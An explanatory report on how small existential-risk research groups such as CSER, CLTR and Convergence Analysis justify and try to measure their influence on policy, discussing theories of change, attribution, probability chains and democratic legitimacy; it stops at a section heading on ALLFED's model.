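# How small existential-risk research organisations argue for and measure their influence on policy

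## What these organisations are and what a theory of change claims

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The core examples in E-International Relations' *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* (2022) are a nuclear winter (cold and darkness caused by smoke from a large nuclear war), a pandemic that infects the whole world, and an artificial intelligence that destroys humanity.

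Some small research organisations work on these dangers full time. They write reports, brief officials, hold workshops and train people, hoping that someone with more power will make a different decision and that the decision will lower the risk. They rely on others because they do not make laws or own the missiles, laboratories or data centres from which the danger would come. Donors fund this work in the same hope, and they reasonably want to know how often it succeeds.

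### Four kinds of organisation

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started it in 2012, and its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015. CSER's *About us* gives the size of the full-time team as fourteen. In January 2025 CSER listed eighteen full-time staff, ten of them in research posts. A few of the others also ran the Institute for Technology and Humanity, the Cambridge institute that houses CSER and two sister centres. The institute's *People* page listed 53 people in 2026.

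CSER acknowledges in *Support us* that it could do none of its work without donors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the same dangers, recommended a grant of $1 million, and its *University of Cambridge* says the institute's support paid for a five-year director's post, which Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. Connelly left the post before the five years were up, and S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. CSER has also hired with public money. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a CSER post, funded by the state research funder UK Research and Innovation, on a programme to give civil servants and other public servants new ways to access research.

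A think tank works more closely with government. Sophie Dannreuther and Angus Mercer left senior British government jobs to found the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in November 2019, Prospect reported. Its staff write proposals on AI, biological risk and how government manages risk in general, and take them directly to senior officials. In 2023 CLTR had nine people and planned to have fifteen by 2025, according to *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a profile by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving.

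The funding is considerable for an organisation of that size. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* announced £4 million in unrestricted funding over three years, plus a promise to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere. If CLTR raises the full £3 million, the total comes to £10 million. CLTR says donors must accept in writing beforehand that they have no influence over the outcomes of its work. This rule protects the content of its advice, but CLTR still has an interest in showing funders that the advice had an effect.

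A third kind of organisation works from inside a legislature. In the British Parliament, an all-party parliamentary group is an informal association of members of both Houses who share an interest, and it has no power to legislate. Its members are busy with other things, so a secretariat, often very small and externally funded, finds speakers, drafts questions and writes briefings. Cambridge students launched the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in 2017, with help from CSER researchers, to make parliamentarians think further ahead. All such groups lapse when Parliament dissolves for an election, as it did in 2024, and must register again to continue.

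Convergence Analysis is an example of the fourth kind, the independent research group, which is not attached to a university or parliament. It is a small non-profit that studies how to reduce existential risk, in recent years mostly risk from AI. Working independently can be precarious. The Center on Long-Term Risk, another independent group, is based in London and studies how advanced AI might cause enormous suffering. Its income fell from £3.38 million in 2022 to £2.31 million in 2024, while its spending rose from £1.72 million to £2.36 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*. Nearly all of its income came from donations. Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) reported a change of executive director that January and asked for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget.

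The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American group, finished 2024 with the smallest team in its history, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2024). One of its co-founders, Tony Barrett, had just left for a risk management post at the US Department of Homeland Security. His move left GCRI with one fewer researcher but gave the government another official who knew the subject. Whether that counts as a loss or a success depends on what GCRI thinks its research is for, which a theory of change is supposed to settle in advance.

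### What a theory of change is

A theory of change is an explicit account, in text or a diagram, of the causal steps by which an organisation's activities are meant to produce the result it wants. The idea comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work. In 1995 the Aspen Institute, an American non-profit, held a roundtable on evaluating community programmes, many of which aimed to reduce poverty. These programmes were hard to test with controlled experiments because each one tried to change a whole neighbourhood in many ways at once. The people involved also often could not explain how the activities would lead to the results. Carol Weiss, an evaluation scholar, proposed that they write down every step so that an evaluator could check each one, and she called the written account a theory of change. International development agencies, charities and government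 departments have since adopted the idea, and a funding applicant without a theory of change can look unprepared.

A theory of change distinguishes outputs, outcomes and final impact, although practitioners use these terms loosely. An output is something the organisation produces, such as a report, a briefing or an event. An outcome is a change in what other people or institutions know, say or do. The final impact is the change that the outcomes are meant to bring about, which for these organisations is a reduction in existential risk.

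*Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, by Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, suggested among other things that Britain work with countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand on light international procedures for extreme risks, as a stepping stone to a formal treaty. The paper is an output. A British decision to approach Japan would be an outcome, and so would a treaty. The final impact would be any reduction in risk the treaty achieved, and many governments would have to act before that could happen.

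In this report, an institutional step is a link in the chain that depends on a decision by a body the organisation does not control, such as a ministry or a parliament. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, makes a similar distinction in its own field between the actors who matter, the levers those actors can pull, and the pathways by which other people may influence whether they pull them. A research organisation generally has no lever of its own and can only try to influence the actors who have one.

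A theory of change only records what its makers believe, and they usually work for the organisation. People tend to overrate what they are attached to and underrate inertia and other influences. A good facilitator therefore asks, for each arrow in the diagram, who will do what, how many people will do it, and why anyone expects it to work. Some also ask for a "theory of no change", an account of how the same activities might fail to produce change.

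### From a report to a lower risk

A hypothetical research group wants to make it harder to build a dangerous virus, so it proposes requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who is ordering what.

| Step | Who decides | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| The group publishes a report calling for compulsory checks | The group | The report and its date |
| An official reads the report | The official | Very little: perhaps an email, a note of a meeting or a citation |
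| The department commits itself to compulsory checks | Ministers and senior officials | The published commitment, though seldom the reasons for it |
| The rule takes effect and companies carry out the checks | Parliament, a regulator and the companies | The text of the rule, inspections, company records |
| The risk of an engineered pandemic falls | Nobody in particular | Nothing directly |

The group controls only the first step. It can make the second more likely by writing a short summary or knowing whom to call, but the official still has to open the document. The third and fourth steps depend on institutions. Any step can fail, so the chance that all of them succeed is no higher than the chance of the least likely one, and usually lower. A department may announce a rule but never find the time to draft it. Companies may apply the rule carelessly, or the dangerous orders may move to a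 country without such a rule.

The steps that outsiders can see most easily are not always the ones the group controls most. Published reports are easy to find, although *Advanced AI Governance* warns that a significant part of the relevant research in its field is unpublished. Commitments and rules are also public. Apart from the last step, the hardest to see is the official's reading of the report, which is where the group either has an influence or does not. An outsider who finds a report from March and a matching commitment from October can't tell from these whether the report influenced the official. She may have read it and changed her mind, but she may equally have decided in February or taken the idea from someone else.

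Founders Pledge says CLTR contributed to extending the horizon of the UK's National Security Risk Assessment, the government's confidential ranking of threats, from two years to five. The extension is a definite outcome, but "contributed to" could describe almost any degree of influence by CLTR.

Two measures make the phrase more precise. The attribution share is the percentage of the outside work behind a policy change that one organisation did, so all the organisations' shares add up to 100%. The counterfactual share is the probability that the change would not have happened without the organisation, and these shares can add up to more or less than 100%.

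Attribution and counterfactual shares differ when several organisations push for the same thing. The resilience paper had three authors from different institutions: Toby Ord at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at CSER; and Angus Mercer at CLTR. Suppose the government had adopted one of their proposals and the three institutions had done equal work. Each would have an attribution share of a third. If any one of them could have persuaded the government alone, removing one would change nothing, so each would have a counterfactual share of zero. If the government would have acted only when all three pushed for the proposal, each would have a counterfactual share of 100%, for a total of 300%. A donor who adds up the claims of three grantees without asking which measure they used can pay for the same policy three times.

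The problem is hard to avoid in a field this small, because the organisations also share people. CSER's staff list of January 2025 includes Dannreuther of CLTR as a research affiliate and Seth Baum, who runs GCRI, as an affiliate and advisory board member.

### Why nobody can observe the final impact

Evaluators of existential-risk work cannot skip the intermediate steps and count catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare. CSER describes the risks as low in probability and high in impact. In many other fields, evaluators can count outcomes directly. Road deaths, for example, are frequent enough that a country can change its seat-belt law and compare the figures before and after.

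A century without a global catastrophe would be very weak evidence that an organisation had reduced the risk of one. In a hypothetical case, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each year and an organisation's work cuts it by a tenth, to 0.9 in 1,000, which would be an extraordinary achievement for a dozen people. The chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe would be about 90.5% without the work (0.999 to the power of 100) and about 91.4% with it (0.9991 to the power of 100). To tell the two annual rates apart with the statistical confidence usual in a medical trial, an evaluator would need roughly 1.5 million years of records from a world with the organisation and as many from a world without it.

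Evaluators cannot compare the world with a copy in which an organisation did no work. Extinction is even harder to evaluate because it would leave no one to record it, so every evaluator will find that it has not happened. A catastrophe would not prove that the work had failed, because an organisation might have halved the risk of an event that then happened anyway.

Some risks are a little easier to measure than others. Asteroids are probably the easiest, because astronomers can count the large ones and calculate their orbits to estimate how likely a collision is. A measure that shortens an ordinary epidemic may well help against an extreme one, but anyone who claims this has to defend the inference. There are no past cases of an AI system permanently escaping human control or of a full nuclear exchange, so even the size of those risks is a matter of judgement.

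So evaluators and the organisations themselves rely on the earlier steps in the theory of change. CSER's first stated aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Under "impact", it lists more than thirty workshops, requests for its expertise from governments and the United Nations, a 2015 conference that led to an open letter on AI research, and workshops at the Vatican that contributed to the papal encyclical on climate change. These are all outputs or outcomes, and CSER gives no figure for the risk itself. Counting workshops cannot show that the encyclical made extinction less likely, which would take a separate argument.

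## Arguments for influencing decisions indirectly

Nobody can count the catastrophes a research group has prevented, so the case for funding one begins with an argument about how research reaches decision-makers. The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a short version of this argument while he directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

### Research as a source of assets

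*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes two stages. Research first creates assets, meaning anything that might help someone decide well. Later, someone uses those assets to make a decision. That person could be a general, a diplomat, a chief executive, a head of state or an AI researcher, and nobody has to know years ahead which it will be.

Researchers can write down some of the assets on his list, such as technical solutions and strategic insights. Others are a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative view of the world, competent and well-motivated advisers, and the credibility, authority and connections that get those advisers heard.

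Dafoe calls the view that research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions the "product model". It suits applied work on a well-defined problem, such as COVID-19 vaccine research, where funders knew beforehand what success would look like. Dafoe thinks researchers help to sustain the product model because a concrete story about what the money will produce helps them win grants, and their careers depend on publications.

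He prefers what he calls the field-building model, in which most of the value lies in the expertise, people, connections and authority that research creates. A project can bring specialists from other disciplines into AI governance and teach its researchers things they never write down. It can give public standing to people who think carefully about long-term risk. It also trains junior researchers, shows which of them are good, and helps them find jobs.

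Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. He thinks the written product accounts for more of the value in AI safety research, but still less than half. He gives no calculation for either estimate, and it is hard to think of data that could have produced one. Both are the judgement of an experienced insider whose own centre stood to gain if funders agreed.

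Dafoe also expects the written product to matter more as a problem becomes clearer and someone urgently needs a text. The extreme case is drafting a constitution for an important new institution. Legislators in several countries have begun writing AI laws since 2020, so by his reasoning the papers should matter more now.

Researchers who adopt the field-building model need not write less, because good papers may still be the best way to build the field. Dafoe compares the model with public funding of basic science, where committees award grants for the quality of the research but governments justify the spending by the trained people, new companies and national expertise that come with it.

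The range of assets a funder should support depends on where the danger lies. If the main threat is a single AI system far more capable than any human, the decisions that matter most will happen in a few laboratories, and a funder should concentrate on those. Dafoe also takes slower dangers seriously, such as new sensors and autonomous weapons making nuclear war more likely. No one person's decision could prevent that. Many ministries and professions would be involved, so he wants a broad portfolio of expertise.

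### The attempt to control the atomic bomb

Dafoe's main example is the international control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched their political consequences. This helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, see in advance that avoiding an arms race would require global control.

The actual attempt at control came in 1945 and 1946, and it depended on circumstances Wells could not have foreseen. The United States and the Soviet Union were bargaining over Eastern Europe, spies were passing secrets, the United Nations' rules were new, and businesses were interested in nuclear energy. Much also depended on the personalities of Truman, Stalin and a few others.

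The most serious plan was the American Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Dafoe believes it would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, almost stopped it. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it poorly. Groves had also been able to convince American decision-makers that their monopoly would last a long time, because he controlled the information about nuclear weapons and the world's supplies of nuclear material.

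Dafoe concludes that a field needs experts on many subjects who can adapt their knowledge to a particular negotiation and whom its participants already trust. He predicts that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance will almost certainly fail, although people learn a great deal by trying to write one. He says he has learned lessons about the problem this way that he finds hard to write down but could apply when a particular situation arises.

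The example is good evidence that a plan written decades early will not fit the eventual negotiation, but weaker evidence for paying to place experts where decisions are made. Oppenheimer and Bush had about as much knowledge and access as scientists can hope for, and international control still failed. Groves had even better access and used it to spread a mistake. A supporter of the product model could also fairly point out that two pieces of writing mattered, Wells's and the report itself.

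### Strategy research

Convergence Analysis is further removed from decisions because its readers are largely other researchers. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson explained the reasoning in an early article that also argued for founding the organisation. They define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". It comes after values research, which is about what to aim for, and before tactics research, which is about how to carry out a plan. For someone who wants to reduce existential risk, a strategic question is how to divide resources between AI and engineered pandemics, and a tactical one is how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI.

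The article argues that people who don't think about strategy still follow an unstated one, which is often wrong. Its example is the belief that when something seems important, one should try to persuade influential people of it.

Rozendal and colleagues think the value of each level of research follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow while researchers work out what the questions are, then fast as each answer opens up new questions, then slow again when the remaining questions are very hard or need information nobody has. At that point an extra researcher does more good by working one level down, on tactics. They place existential-risk research early on the strategy curve and conclude that the field should prioritise strategy research over other kinds.

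They have no data showing where the field is on the curve, but others share the impression that it lacks direction. *Advanced AI Governance* describes a lack of clarity about the field's different research programmes. Convergence Analysis later argued that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods can reliably predict the future of AI, and recommended testing strategies against several scenarios.

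Rozendal and colleagues also describe when their advice would be wrong. If enough usable knowledge already exists and too few people act on it, lobbying would be a better use of the money. If human-level AI is close, acting on today's best guess may be better than building a strategy from the top down. The article also quotes Dafoe, who gave newcomers different advice. He told them to get a feel for the research landscape and not to try to find the single most neglected, highest-leverage problem.

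*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is a later example of this kind of research. It starts from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race for artificial superintelligence: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of a great-power war, of losing control of the system and of undermining liberal democracy. The paper can have an effect even if no official reads it, if it persuades the analysts who advise officials.

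### Theories of victory

In *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), Convergence Analysis asked the field to define its end goal. A theory of victory, a term from warfare, describes the conditions for winning and a broad strategy for reaching them. The post proposes "existential security" as the goal, a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. Keeping the risk at a moderate level would not be enough, because the catastrophe would almost certainly happen eventually.

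The post requires an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The lower end of that range is surprisingly lax. If the risk is the same every year, an expected 500 years to failure means a 0.2% risk each year and about an 18% chance of catastrophe within a century. With an expected 5,000 years, the chance within a century is about 2%.

The end state must also leave humanity's options open. A strategy for reaching it has to be plausible, which rules out asking every major AI company to voluntarily stop at once. It has to specify actions, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. And it should work in different futures, if necessary as a set of "if this happens, do that" instructions.

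In a post, Convergence Analysis compares three candidates. A moratorium would stop AI development beyond some threshold, but it would need unprecedented global coordination and tight control of computing power. An "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or an agency equipped with one, could enforce such a limit, but a mistake by its builders might be impossible to correct. "Defensive acceleration" would keep protective technologies ahead of offensive ones, but people often cannot tell in advance which kind a technology will be. Convergence Analysis does not choose between the three, but it urges organisations to state their own preferences.

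One benefit would be to expose conflicts, since a group working for a worldwide moratorium and a group working to keep one country far ahead may be undoing each other's efforts without realising it. Where nobody can yet choose an end state, the post suggests measures that would help with several, such as raising public awareness and expanding the capabilities of AI governance organisations. In practice, this comes close to Dafoe's field-building.

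Other researchers have since asked similar questions. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, sort about 400 research questions mainly by four scenarios and ask what a successful end state would be in each. They favour building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development worldwide, and then using it. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine visions in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all nine, while a bigger American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve a balance of power.

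The resemblance does not show that Convergence's post influenced either report. BlueDot's *The Proposal Landscape*, a unit of a training course, lists the post as optional reading, which is clearer evidence of influence. At least one course designer thought the post useful, but that is still far from influencing a government decision.

### Multiplying the steps

The length of the path matters because every step can fail. If S1, S2 and so on are the steps, the probability that all of them succeed is

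P(all) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2) × …

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is the probability of one step in a world where all the earlier steps have already succeeded. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical strategy group, with invented numbers.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The group completes a sound analysis | 0.8 | 0.8 |
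| A policy institute turns it into a proposal | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| A government adopts the proposal | 0.3 | 0.072 |
| The measure works and lowers the risk | 0.5 | 0.036 |
| The change would not have happened anyway | 0.2 | 0.0072 |

The last factor is the counterfactual share. The result is a 0.72% chance, or about 1 in 139, that the project lowers the risk when nothing else would have.

None of the five estimates looks outlandish, but small errors in them multiply. If each is 1.5 times too high, their product is about 7.6 times too high (1.5^5), and the true chance of success is roughly 1 in 1,050. A donor who funded a hundred independent projects like this would have about a 51% chance of at least one success on the original estimates and about 9% on the corrected ones.

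There is some reason to expect errors in this direction. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen. They start from the chance of a single event and adjust too little for the number of events.

Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of success might be worth funding if the reduction in risk is large. But with stakes this high, almost any chance will seem worth funding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a greater expected value than saving a billion lives. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that such calculations are least reliable for tiny, poorly known probabilities, which is where the field uses them most. Multiplying the chain of estimates is more useful to a donor for comparing two projects than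 for checking whether the result for one project is above zero.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make success look too unlikely. *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%, and Silver's estimate was 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave him a 75% chance of the nomination.

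Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the fallacy and found three errors in such reasoning. People forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier successes, or adjust it too little. They overlook other routes to the same end. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can push the estimated probability of almost anything towards zero. He called the method doomed and advised against using it at all.

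The first two errors could easily occur in the hypothetical chain. Someone who gives a government a 0.3 chance of adopting the proposal may be thinking of an average proposal, but this one already has a policy institute behind it. If the right figure is 0.6, the product doubles to 1.44%. If the group also has three independent routes, such as three different governments, each with a 1.44% chance, the probability that at least one works is about 4.3%, or 1 in 23. With adjustments that a reasonable person might accept, the estimate for much the same work now ranges from 1 in 1,050 to 1 in 23.

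However, extra routes may not be independent. If all three governments take their lead from Washington, they are closer to one route than to three. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error to Silver's, in which a long list of alternatives makes an event look too likely. Routes through other organisations make the policy more likely, but they also make it more likely that the policy would have been adopted without the group, which lowers the last factor in the table.

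In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) defended his step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, which Yudkowsky had criticised. He said he had made every probability conditional on the previous steps and knew of no serious alternative route. He admitted that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and then update one's beliefs enough, but still thought the method was better than guessing the final figure in one go. He pointed to businesses that estimate in steps how many people will become customers. Those businesses can check their estimates against sales, which a group hoping to change a treaty cannot do.

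Political scientists had a similar argument decades earlier. In their book *Implementation*, Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky compared putting a policy into practice to multiplying probabilities. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, added conditional probabilities and alternative chances of success, and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. She also used the mathematics to recommend tactics, including persistence, obtaining approvals as a package and building a bandwagon. For example, a government that has a 0.3 chance of saying yes each time it is asked has about a 0.66 chance of saying yes at least once in three attempts, if the attempts are independent. Often they are not independent, because the person who first refused is still in office.

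The chain is more useful for finding weak steps than for producing a final number. The group has the most control over the first factor in the table but the least to gain from improving it. Perfecting the analysis would raise that factor from 0.8 to 1 and the product by only a quarter. Choosing a problem that nobody else is working on might raise the last factor from 0.2 to 0.4, which would double the product.

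### Testing claims about field-building

Field-building is hard to audit because the people it may eventually help, and the decisions they will face, are unknown. If no policy changes for ten years, a field-builder can say that the opportunity has not come yet. Tony Barrett's move from GCRI into government could count as a success for field-building, but if he had stayed, GCRI could have said it was keeping expertise in the field. Because the theory fits both outcomes, it gives donors no way to tell a good group from a poor one.

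Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge that the value of a strategy project is hard to assess even after it has finished, because consequences are difficult to trace back to particular research. In reply to a comment, Rozendal added that companies can learn from their profits whether a strategy works, but existential-risk organisations have no such feedback.

One commenter on their article doubted that this kind of research could reliably find many more considerations important enough to change the field's priorities, but said Convergence could disprove this by delivering valuable strategy research within a few years. Convergence has since published *The Manhattan Trap* and the post on theories of victory, among other work. But nobody had agreed on what would count as valuable, so both sides can still claim to be right.

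The better reply to the objection is that parts of a field-building claim can be tested if the organisation commits to specific claims in advance. A group that trains researchers could predict how many of them will hold advisory or regulatory posts in five years, then compare them with applicants it narrowly rejected. If the rejected applicants are just as likely to hold such posts, the training added little. A group that claims to have officials' trust could name the officials, and an evaluator could ask them whether they trust it.

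Dafoe later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, so at least one person from the field got close to important decisions. That alone does not show that his years in Oxford got him the job, or that the company decides differently because of him. Tests like these could show that a field-building programme does not work, but could not confirm a figure like 80%.

### Harmful influence

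Influence can also make things worse. Rozendal and colleagues warn that researchers who approach the wrong policymakers, or approach the right ones badly, can make governments less likely to take existential risk seriously. They also worry that countries will adopt AI policies prematurely, since a hasty rule by a major power can close off better strategies and be hard to reverse. Research can also give malicious people ideas. If it exaggerates how uncertain everything is, it may hold back careful organisations while careless ones press ahead.

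These organisations argue that strategy research is less likely than direct action to cause harm, because its recommendations are general and others have time to correct them before anyone acts. That is plausible, but the same generality and delay also make it less likely to do good. If a project has a 0.72% chance of lowering existential risk and a 0.5% chance of raising it by the same amount, its net benefit is equivalent to a 0.22% chance of lowering the risk. A small error in either figure could make the project harmful on balance.

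A clever strategy from the early nuclear years could have turned out very badly. Shortly after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to impose disarmament on most of the world. He thought any wars this required would be brief. Convergence Analysis counts this as a theory of victory. Albert Einstein considered and rejected a preventive war of this kind because he expected that even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and require policing the Soviet Union for generations.

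Cremer and Kemp use "response risk" to mean the danger that a remedy itself does harm. They fear that talk of extinction will help governments justify emergency powers. They point out that the threat of nuclear war gave American presidents sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and led to unprecedented secrecy in the military and intelligence services. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster.

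Staying silent also carries risks, because others will make policy anyway. Rozendal and colleagues accept that researchers may sometimes have to step in to limit the damage, even if it would have been better for everyone to wait. They recommend that AI policy work focus for now on the near and medium term, where people can still learn from it and mistakes are less likely to cause lasting harm.

### Democratic legitimacy

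Cremer and Kemp also question who should have this influence. They argue that the dominant approach in the field combines three uncommon beliefs, which are that it is good for humans to develop into something beyond human, that the right action is the one that creates the most total well-being, and that effects on the very distant future matter most. Under the original definition of existential risk, it would be a catastrophe if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology, which most people would probably find strange. The field's main centres are also in and around a few elite universities, and much of its money comes from very rich donors.

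Cremer and Kemp argue that existential-risk scholars are quickly and deliberately gaining influence, in reply to the objection that scholars only give advice and do not make decisions. A report by the UN Secretary-General uses the term "existential risks", Boris Johnson referred to Toby Ord while prime minister, and CLTR passes prominent scholars' advice to the British government. Cremer and Kemp say that Ord's book *The Precipice* supports research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development, and that a CLTR report for British policymakers echoed this recommendation. They see this as a contestable judgement about which risks are worth taking, made without the public having a say.

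Elected ministers can still refuse the advice, and they hear from many other unrepresentative groups. If existential-risk researchers withdrew, companies and other lobbyists would keep trying to influence ministers. The objection also matters less for some proposals than for others. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, so a requirement to check orders for synthetic DNA does not depend on unusual beliefs about the distant future. But Bostrom has argued that preventing some catastrophes might require extreme and ubiquitous surveillance. Such surveillance would itself be dangerous, and people with different values will disagree about whether to accept that danger to avoid another.

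Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions, to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, and to let the public deliberate on the policies they propose. Research groups could do the first two with little effort. Public deliberation is harder to fit into Dafoe's model, where much of the value comes from giving authority and private access to people the field already considers thoughtful. A group that succeeds in following his advice will become more like the small, influential elite that Cremer and Kemp describe.

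## Published diagrams and numerical models

Dafoe and Convergence Analysis argue in general terms that research can reach decision-makers indirectly. To check whether one organisation's research does, an outsider needs that organisation's own account of the steps, preferably written before anyone knew the result. Few research organisations seem to have published one by July 2020, when Michael Aird asked *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams?* (2020) on an online forum for people who try to do good effectively. He knew of only two public diagrams. He had helped to draw one at Convergence Analysis, which he had recently left, and the other belonged to the Happier Lives Institute, a charity that studies how to make people happier.

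By December Aird and his readers had found four more, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rethink Priorities, Animal Charity Evaluators and Leverage Research. He had not searched systematically, so there were probably others. Of the six organisations, only Convergence and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked mainly on existential risk.

### The missing arrows

Convergence's diagram showed its activities and the outcomes it hoped for, but had no arrows linking each activity or outcome to the outcomes it was meant to produce. Convergence explained in its strategic plan that there were a great many connections and that the staff "wished to avoid cluttering the diagram".

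Arrows add clutter to a theory of change diagram, but they are the part that can be wrong. A diagram with four activities and five outcomes has room for 20 arrows from activities to outcomes. Each arrow may be present or absent, so the same nine boxes fit more than a million different theories (2^20). Without the arrows, a reader cannot count the steps between a report and a lower risk, so she cannot multiply the probabilities of those steps. If the organisation's workshops change nobody's mind, she does not know which outcomes have become less likely, and the organisation can always reply that it expected those outcomes to come from something else.

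A diagram can keep its arrows and still be readable. In 2021 Nuño Sempere drew two large diagrams for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a group of two people, and put what he guessed were the main pathways in bold. A critic could then dispute those pathways without going through all the others. His colleague Ozzie Gooen still found the diagrams messy and thought they needed about 30% fewer boxes. Matt Lerner, another contributor to Aird's discussion, suggested a limit of about twenty boxes. He had just finished a project with one of the largest American foundations, where he saw pages of tiny boxes that few people would read.

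Besides arrows, a diagram should show what part other factors play, according to BetterEvaluation, a source of guidance for evaluators. Ray Taylor, who thought both of Aird's examples weak, wanted a diagram to show how one specific change would happen and whether the chain was too long to work. He said many researchers hold a theory without noticing it, in which a clever person does research and publishes it, civil servants turn it into a policy, wise politicians approve it, someone finds the money, and officials carry it out well. Making a policy requires every step to succeed, so an opponent needs only one success to block it. Taylor said the coal industry's theory was much shorter. The industry spread confusion about climate science and captured Congress, which was enough to block carbon taxes.

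### Whether to publish

Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute found making the diagram painful but very useful. He thought that without it the plan would have been less well thought out and each member of the team would have had a different one in mind. Making it also led staff to survey the people they hoped to influence about their doubts over measures of happiness, and to base the research agenda on the answers.

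Aird listed similar benefits. An organisation might notice that answering a question its researchers find fascinating would not lead to any outcome it wants. It might realise that its plan depends on a few particular readers, and spend more time getting to know them. He said the diagram had helped Convergence find ways to measure its progress. Publishing the plan would also let donors judge it, and support something better if it was misguided.

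Max Daniel wanted nearly all organisations to plan explicitly and usually to publish the plan. He expected most of the benefit to come from leaders thinking harder because they knew others would read the plan, and less from feedback. He had seen managers try to measure a programme's effect after several years and have to rely on memory because they had not recorded how participants were doing at the start. They would have foreseen this problem if they had followed any standard planning process.

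Lukas Gloor, who had worked at a small research organisation, thought that writing down paths to impact is tedious and leaves out so much that the document is hardly useful. He thought such an organisation should hire people who think about those paths every day. He preferred to have one person write up what could be improved and the core staff discuss the hardest questions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, worried that the best written version of a plan can be "dumber than your real internal sense of it". If so, an organisation that publishes the written version but follows its internal sense misleads its readers.

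Some also worry that leaders will write whatever is easiest to defend. Daniel accepted that this happens but thought organisations could largely prevent it. Another contributor suspected that some organisations avoid the exercise because they fear a clear diagram might show that a well-funded project would achieve nothing useful, and people might lose their jobs.

Publishing can also expose a strategy to rivals or opponents, as Aird pointed out. Gloor kept one of his own documents private for a different reason. It scored things his organisation could try to accumulate, such as money, connections and sympathetic computer scientists, by how useful they would be in different futures, and he feared that outsiders would think he saw people as instruments. He says that major changes the organisation made in 2017 strongly reflected the document's conclusions. If so, a good plan worked without being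 published, but his account is the only evidence outsiders have.

A diagram can also make one future look inevitable. For this reason, *ParEvo*, an article about an online method for groups to explore alternative futures, presents the method as a complement to theories of change. It uses two exercises that CSER ran in 2021 and 2022 as examples.

All of this evidence is personal experience, and nobody in the discussion compared organisations that had diagrams with similar ones that didn't. Plant's account is the most convincing because he could name a decision that the diagram changed. Gloor may well be right that a small, experienced team gains little from drawing one. But a published diagram would still help a donor who wants to know whether the team influences policy, because even one drawn to impress donors records what the team expected before the results came in. A group worried about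 exposure could publish the names of the ministries it hopes to influence and give the names of individual officials only to an evaluator.

### How ALLFED's model works

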